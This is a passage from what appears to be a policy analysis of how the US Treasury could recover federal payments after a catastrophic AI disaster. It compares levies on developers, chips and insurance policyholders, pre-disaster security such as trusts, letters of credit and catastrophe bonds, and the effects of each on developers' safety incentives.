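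Congress would have to write the law carefully to reach that money, because a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, and a levy on AI revenue alone would give companies a reason to book more of their income under other products. Congress could charge the whole corporate group, much as the Act combines affiliated insurers when calculating a deductible. Shavell also suggests making parent companies liable, which reduces risk if they have money at stake and can control the subsidiary.

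These large companies depend on AI to different extents, but none is fully insulated from it. Roytburg reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in one recent quarter. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose some of its ability to pay just as the government asked it for money. But it would still have its stores and other businesses, so it would probably remain a much safer payer than a company that sells only AI.

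Demand for AI might also survive a disaster. People did not stop using banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and the surviving banks could afford the FDIC's charge. According to Landymore, OpenAI's president says businesses now provide most of the company's revenue, and a business that has built AI into its daily work may find it hard to stop using it. Even if Anthropic lost half its third-quarter revenue, it would still take in $8.5 billion a quarter, six times what it took in a year earlier.

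However, the comparison with banks has a weak point. In 2023 the government removed depositors' main reason to leave by protecting their deposits, but compensating the victims of an AI disaster would not make the models safer, so customers would still have a reason to leave. Many might stay anyway if they thought the problem was limited to one product.

In that case, rivals could gain much of the business. By June 2026 the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over how the military could use them. The department said it would use a wider range of AI suppliers, so its spending presumably stayed in the industry.

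In the example, suppose Anthropic failed and OpenAI had to repay the $50 billion alone. If none of Anthropic's sales moved to OpenAI, a 5 percent levy would raise $2 billion a year, just enough to pay the interest at 4 percent. If half of them moved, OpenAI could repay the debt in about 20 years. If all of them moved, it would take about 12 years, the same as if both companies had survived.

This case is fairly convincing for a loss of tens of billions of dollars that customers blame on one company. It is much weaker if customers blame AI itself, because they may have no rival to move to. It also depends on large parent companies being among the payers. Without them, repayment takes a decade or more even in the favorable examples, while the Act gives commercial policyholders less than six years.

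### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Customers' behavior after smaller AI incidents would be the most useful evidence. If a serious failure at one developer reduced its sales but left the industry's total about the same, rivals could probably pay much of a levy. If total sales fell, a levy on the industry would be much riskier. To measure these changes, researchers would need revenue figures that all developers calculate in the same way, and researchers do not have such figures now.

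Share prices could also provide evidence, now that Anthropic is publicly traded. After an accident involving a rival's model, researchers could check whether Anthropic's shares rose or fell relative to the market. A rise would suggest that investors expected Anthropic to gain customers, and a fall that they expected the whole industry to suffer. A few small incidents would not prove what would happen after a catastrophe, especially because investors might expect a very different government response.

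A developer's ability to pay would also depend partly on its contracts. A company that could cancel most of its computing commitments when sales fell would have a much better chance of surviving than one that had to keep paying. Regulators could also ask whether banks would still lend to the developer and whether its largest customers could leave at short notice.

The government could collect much of this information through the yearly AI loss scenarios that Carpenter and colleagues propose. Besides asking insurers what a hypothetical disaster would cost, it could ask developers what they would have left if their revenue halved, their investors stopped funding them, or an official order took their best models offline for six months.

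## Charging other payers, or taking security in advance

Congress could charge people whose income does not depend on AI, or require AI developers to provide money or a solvent company's guarantee before a disaster. Either approach would make repayment more likely than relying on what developers earn afterward, but charging outsiders would leave developers with much less reason to be careful.

### Five possible payers

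To repay $50 billion in ten years, a levy would have to raise $5 billion a year before interest. The figures below for the levy bases are the latest available, and some are rough.

| Who pays | Base | 1 percent raises each year | Rate needed for $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, $108 billion | $1.1 billion | 4.6% |
| Buyers of AI chips and computing | Spending on AI infrastructure, about $400 billion | $4 billion | 1.25% |
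| Businesses that use AI | Their payments to Anthropic and OpenAI, under $108 billion | under $1.1 billion | over 4.6% |
| All commercial policyholders | Premiums in the terrorism program's lines, $327 billion in 2025 | $3.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Taxpayers | Federal revenue, a little over $5 trillion | about $50 billion | 0.1% |

A levy on developers would be simple to collect, since each company could report its AI revenue every quarter and pay a percentage of it. Congress would have to define a frontier developer, perhaps by the computing power it uses in training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produce few sales to tax, so the levy would give customers a reason to switch to them. Careful developers would object most, because they would pay the same rate as the company that caused the disaster. Developers' AI revenue is also the base most directly exposed to bankruptcies,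 lost customers and bans.

A levy on AI chips would have a larger base and need fewer companies to collect it. A handful of suppliers could add it to each sale, as with an excise tax. If Congress also taxed rented cloud computing, it would have to credit the tax already paid on the chips to avoid taxing the same computing twice. Developers would still bear much of the cost. If suppliers passed on a 1 percent levy in full, Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments could eventually cost it close to $9 billion more.

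The $400 billion figure is a projection in the report by Trout and colleagues, and actual spending in 2026 may be higher. But after a disaster, chip sales might collapse even if most customers kept paying developers for AI, because companies buy chips for the growth they expect and can keep running existing models on chips they already own. Chipmakers and cloud companies would fight the levy, and so would universities that use the same chips for weather or drug research.

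A tax on what businesses pay to use AI would have almost the same base as a levy on developers, because those payments are the developers' revenue. If demand for AI collapsed, revenue from the tax and the levy would fall equally.

Congress could instead put a surcharge on the insurance policies of businesses that use AI. If these businesses paid half of all covered premiums, a 1 percent surcharge would raise about $1.6 billion. Most of them would survive, but insurers would struggle to identify them because so much ordinary software now contains AI. A business could also avoid the surcharge by giving up AI or hiding its use. The FDIC avoided a similar problem by basing its charge on banks' past deposits, and Congress could base the surcharge on AI use in the year before the disaster. Small firms that used a chatbot to write emails would reasonably object that they had only bought a product.

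A surcharge on all commercial policyholders would not require working out who uses AI, and the Treasury already has rules for collecting one. It would probably still raise substantial revenue after a disaster. After September 11, property insurance premiums rose by 5 percent, according to Trout and colleagues, so a percentage surcharge would have raised slightly more on those policies. They also warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown. Premiums would then fall, since many of them depend on payrolls and sales. But even if they fell by a fifth, a 1 percent surcharge would raise $2.6 billion a year.

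A roofing company that had never used AI would have a stronger complaint about paying this surcharge than it has under the terrorism program, because terrorists attack the country as a whole, while an AI developer sells a product for profit. The best answer is that the federal money in this example pays claims on commercial insurance policies, so the group of policyholders that pays the surcharge also receives the benefit. That answer is fair to businesses whose policies cover AI losses, but not to those whose insurers have excluded such losses.

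Taxpayers are the safest group to charge. The government could recover the $50 billion in a single year by raising its total revenue by about 1 percent, or could simply add it to the national debt. Few people would notice, which makes this option easy for Congress but is also the main objection to it. Nothing would force Congress to recover the money, and a developer that makes losses pays little income tax, so it might contribute almost nothing.

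### Money and promises secured before the disaster

Regulators often demand security from companies that might leave others to pay for damage. Malone and Winslow (2018) list the usual forms of security for restoring land after industrial use, including surety bonds, letters of credit, pooled bonds, insurance and trust funds. The Price-Anderson Act requires similar proof from nuclear operators that they can pay.

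Ordinary liability insurance won't provide enough security for an AI catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as different. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. After a disaster, claims under those promises could compete with the Treasury's.

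With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the Treasury on demand, then recovers the money from the developer if it can. The promise normally holds even if the developer goes bankrupt. At an assumed fee of 1 percent a year, $1 billion of cover would cost $10 million a year. The bank would probably count the letter against the developer's credit limit, so the true cost would be higher. Letters usually run for a year, and a worried bank might refuse to renew. The Treasury should insist on a right to take the money if that happens and the developer can't find a replacement.

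A trust fund is safer because the developer pays cash in advance to an independent trustee, who can release it only under agreed conditions. The cost is the return the developer gives up. If it could earn 12 percent by investing in its business and the trust earned 4 percent, each $1 billion in the trust would cost it $80 million a year.

US rules let offshore oil companies build up accounts to pay for removing old wells and platforms. In 2024 regulators dropped a requirement to pledge Treasury securities once an account exceeds the FDIC's insurance limit (Troutman Pepper 2024). That makes the accounts easier to use, but the trustee of a fund for AI disasters should avoid large uninsured deposits, since the disaster might also weaken banks.

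Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up cash, which a separate company holds as collateral, and earn interest plus an extra payment called the spread. They get their principal back unless the specified disaster happens, in which case some or all of it pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme AI risks and push developers to adopt tougher safety standards.

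The catastrophe bond market is large, but most of it covers natural disasters. Investors held $65.6 billion in outstanding bonds at the end of June, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The largest issue of the second quarter was $1.5 billion, so a $50 billion bond for one AI disaster is unrealistic.

Cyber and terrorism bonds are a better guide to what AI bonds might raise. Artemis reports that the main market for cyber bonds provided only $1.235 billion of cover at the end of 2025, and that the largest issue is $300 million. Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism reinsurer, has £200 million of cover from bonds and pays a 5.5 percent spread on the latest one (Wells 2026, *Pool Re lifts ILS protection to £200m with latest cat bond*).

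Investors also charge heavily for unfamiliar risks. The average bond issued in the second quarter of 2026 paid a spread of 2.29 times the expected loss. A recent set of cyber bonds from the insurer Beazley paid an average spread of 8.83 percent for an expected loss of 1.39 percent, and Artemis put their average multiple of expected loss at 6.84. In 2024 Beazley paid 12.25 percent for a slightly lower risk. At the recent cyber price, $1 billion of AI cover would cost $88 million a year.

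AI bonds might cost more than that. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom coincide with stock market crashes, but an AI disaster could easily cause a crash. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so somebody would still have to pay for a detailed assessment of the risk. The bond's price might reveal something about what investors believe, but it wouldn't replace that assessment.

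A parent-company guarantee costs much less. Alphabet could promise to pay up to $10 billion towards a disaster that Google's models caused, which is a little more than five weeks of profit at its 2024 rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent, but they could ask large investors to act as guarantors. The 2024 offshore oil rules let outside guarantors limit their promises to a fixed amount or to particular leases. AI guarantees would probably need a similar limit, since Amazon is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for Anthropic. However, a guarantee is still only a promise, and the guarantor may depend on AI too.

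Finally, Congress could charge developers a partial premium in advance and recoup the rest later, combining two of the approaches GAO considered for terrorism. A premium of 0.5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise $540 million a year. Raising $5 billion at that rate would take about nine years, so the premium's main value would be its effect on developers' behavior.

| Security | Who provides the money if the developer fails | Yearly cost of $1 billion of cover | How much it might cover |
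|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | A bank | $10 million, at an assumed 1% fee | Perhaps several billion dollars for a strong developer |
| Trust fund | The fund | $80 million, at an assumed 8-point loss of return | Whatever the developer can spare |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | $88 million, at a recent cyber price | Perhaps $1 billion at first |
| Parent guarantee | The parent or an investor | Little, unless the guarantor charges a fee | $10 billion or more for the largest groups |
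| Partial premium | The premium fund | Depends on the rate and how long it takes to build up | $540 million a year at 0.5% of revenue |

### What a levy does to a developer's incentives

Suppose a safety program would cut the chance of a disaster that would cost the Treasury $50 billion from 2 percent to 1 percent. The program would reduce the expected federal payment by $500 million. How much of this saving would go to the developer that paid for the program?

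If Anthropic and OpenAI repaid the Treasury in proportion to their revenue, Anthropic would owe about $31.5 billion after a disaster. Running the program would reduce its expected bill by $315 million. If commercial policyholders repaid the Treasury instead, a developer that bought $50 million of covered insurance a year would owe less than $8 million. Running the program would reduce its expected bill by about $76,000, so the surcharge would give it almost no financial reason to do so. Lawsuits and lost customers would still matter to the developer under either levy.

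Charging only developers therefore looks much better for safety, but the $315 million figure assumes that Anthropic would survive to pay its share. The levy most affects developers that expect to survive, and these may include a rival of the company responsible.

Security doesn't automatically solve this. A developer with $60 billion in assets can lose $60 billion whether or not $10 billion of those assets are in a trust. The trust reserves that money for the disaster but doesn't increase what the owners stand to lose. Security improves safety only if it makes the owners keep more money in the business, or if someone charges the developer more for taking risks. A bank might do so when it sets the fee for a letter of credit, though it would mainly be judging whether the developer can repay.

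A premium that varied with risk would have a more direct effect. Trout argues that developers would also learn from risk-based fees which dangers they must reduce to pay less. Suppose the rate ranged from 0.25 percent of revenue for the safest developers to 1 percent for the riskiest. For Anthropic, the difference would be $510 million a year, whether or not a disaster ever happened. Regulators would have to base the rate on things they could observe. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from secret national-security tests of models, and a federal premium could use the same scores.

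### Would developers police each other?

Supporters of shared liability hope that developers will watch their rivals closely if they have to pay for those rivals' mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents this as a way to slow the race between companies, because each would lose money if another neglected safety. Amazon's researchers have shown that an outside company with a stake in a developer can find weaknesses in its models.

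But shared liability gives each company a reason to leave safety spending to the others. Suppose five developers would split a loss equally, and a $100 million inspection program would reduce the group's expected losses by $300 million. Each company would save only $60 million, so none would pay for the program alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $20 million to save $60 million.

A mutual insurer could make everyone contribute. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. They work for a company that insures AI, so they may be more optimistic than most people about what insurance can do, but the idea has precedents.

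Nuclear power provides the closest example. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as Trout notes. An operator that ignored the institute could therefore put its insurance at risk. Trout and colleagues say this arrangement has been critical to the industry's self-regulation. It is hard to tell how much safety the arrangement adds, because federal inspectors also supervise every plant. Nuclear operators also have less to fear from sharing information, since many do not compete for the same customers.

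Fierce rivals can also form mutuals. Many of the largest US law firms insure each other, according to Oxford Law Blogs. Shipowners have run mutual clubs for liabilities at sea for about 170 years, and these clubs now cover over 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But shipping clubs have many members and a steady flow of claims, so they can learn which owners are careless. An AI mutual might have five members and no catastrophic claims. If one member caused a disaster, the other four would have to pay most of the losses.

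Research on small loans gives a reason to doubt that shared liability would make AI developers monitor one another. Some lenders make borrowers in a group cover each other's missed payments, which should encourage them to monitor one another. The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan studied a bank in the Philippines that removed this rule for randomly chosen groups, and found that defaults did not rise. The borrowers still met in groups, so social pressure may have been enough without the shared debt. AI developers are very different from village borrowers, but the experiment shows that shared liability does not always have the effect its supporters expect.

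Shared liability could even lead a developer to keep quiet about a serious flaw common to all leading models, if publicity would raise everyone's premiums or scare off customers. Members might also use the mutual's standards to keep out new competitors. An AI mutual would therefore need independent inspectors and a duty to report serious incidents to the government. With those protections it could probably improve safety somewhat, but members' policing of one another is too uncertain to be the main reason for choosing a narrow levy.

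### Companies that can escape through bankruptcy

There is better evidence on how companies behave when they can leave others to pay for their damage, though it comes from oil and gas. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage their own assets could not cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the price on a driller's ability to pay and its safety record.

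Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the effects. Small companies produced less oil and gas, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and its social costs may have exceeded its benefits.

The results suggest that small drillers had given too little weight to a bill they could escape through bankruptcy. They changed their behavior when they had to pay for insurance in advance. A developer that depends on its next funding round may respond similarly, since a levy that might come years later probably affects its decisions less than a fee due next month. A company may also expect a government rescue, which would further weaken the effect of a future levy.

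We can't estimate from the Texas study how large the effect would be for AI, because insurers could judge drillers by their past performance and there were many small companies to compare. AI development could also shift towards larger companies, as drilling did. If every AI developer had to provide $10 billion of security, smaller companies would have to stop developing frontier models or sell themselves to bigger ones. That might improve safety, but it would leave fewer companies to share a later levy.

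### A mixed design for the $50 billion case

The most promising design would take limited security from developers and use a broad surcharge to guarantee the rest. Before a disaster, Anthropic and OpenAI would each provide $10 billion of security, half in a trust and half in a letter of credit. They would also pay a premium averaging 0.5 percent of revenue and jointly buy a $1 billion catastrophe bond. This scenario assumes the disaster comes after five years of premiums, with revenue staying at its current level.

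| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Security from the developer responsible | $10.0 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | $1.0 billion |
| Five years of premiums | $2.7 billion |
| Left to recoup | $36.3 billion |

At 4 percent interest, the Treasury would need about $4.5 billion a year to recover the remaining $36.3 billion in ten years. Developers would contribute 2 percent of their AI revenue, and commercial policyholders would pay the rest. The Treasury would recalculate the policyholders' surcharge each year, as it can under the terrorism program. The table assumes that Anthropic caused the disaster and that premiums in the covered lines stay at $327 billion.

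| What happens to developers | Developers pay each year | Policyholders pay each year | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep all their revenue | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.7% |
| Both lose half their revenue | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.0% |
| Anthropic closes and none of its sales move to OpenAI | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion | 1.1% |
| The government stops all AI sales | nothing | $4.5 billion | 1.4% |

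The Treasury would recover its money even if the whole AI industry stopped selling. In that case, a business with $100,000 of covered premiums would pay about $1,370 a year, compared with about $710 if both developers kept all their revenue. With no security and no levy on developers, the surcharge would be 1.9 percent, or about $1,890 a year for the same business. If both developers kept all their revenue, Congress could avoid surcharging policyholders by charging developers about 4.1 percent, but this would further strain companies that might already be losing money.

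Under the costs assumed earlier, the security would cost each developer $450 million a year before any disaster. With the premium included, Anthropic would pay about $790 million a year, or 1.2 percent of its revenue, and OpenAI $650 million, or 1.6 percent. They would also share the $88 million cost of the bond. Developers would probably object to paying this much for a disaster that might never happen. Policyholders would object to paying anything at all. For smaller developers, the security would have to depend on their size and risk, or it would shut them out.

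The Treasury would also need to know whose security to draw on. An investigation might take months, and a lawsuit much longer. The Treasury could draw $5 billion from each developer's security at first, then settle the balance once an independent panel had decided who was responsible. Congress would have to write that power into the security agreements before the disaster, or a court might freeze the money.

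The design depends far more on the broad surcharge than on the security. Developers' money covers just over a quarter of the $50 billion before the levy begins, and developers could fail to make their later payments. The design's safety benefits depend mostly on whether regulators can set sensible risk-based premiums.

It also fails for much larger losses. If the Treasury paid $1 trillion, the same security would cover less than 2 percent of that. Commercial policyholders would face a surcharge of about 37 percent for ten years, so nearly all of the cost would probably fall on taxpayers.
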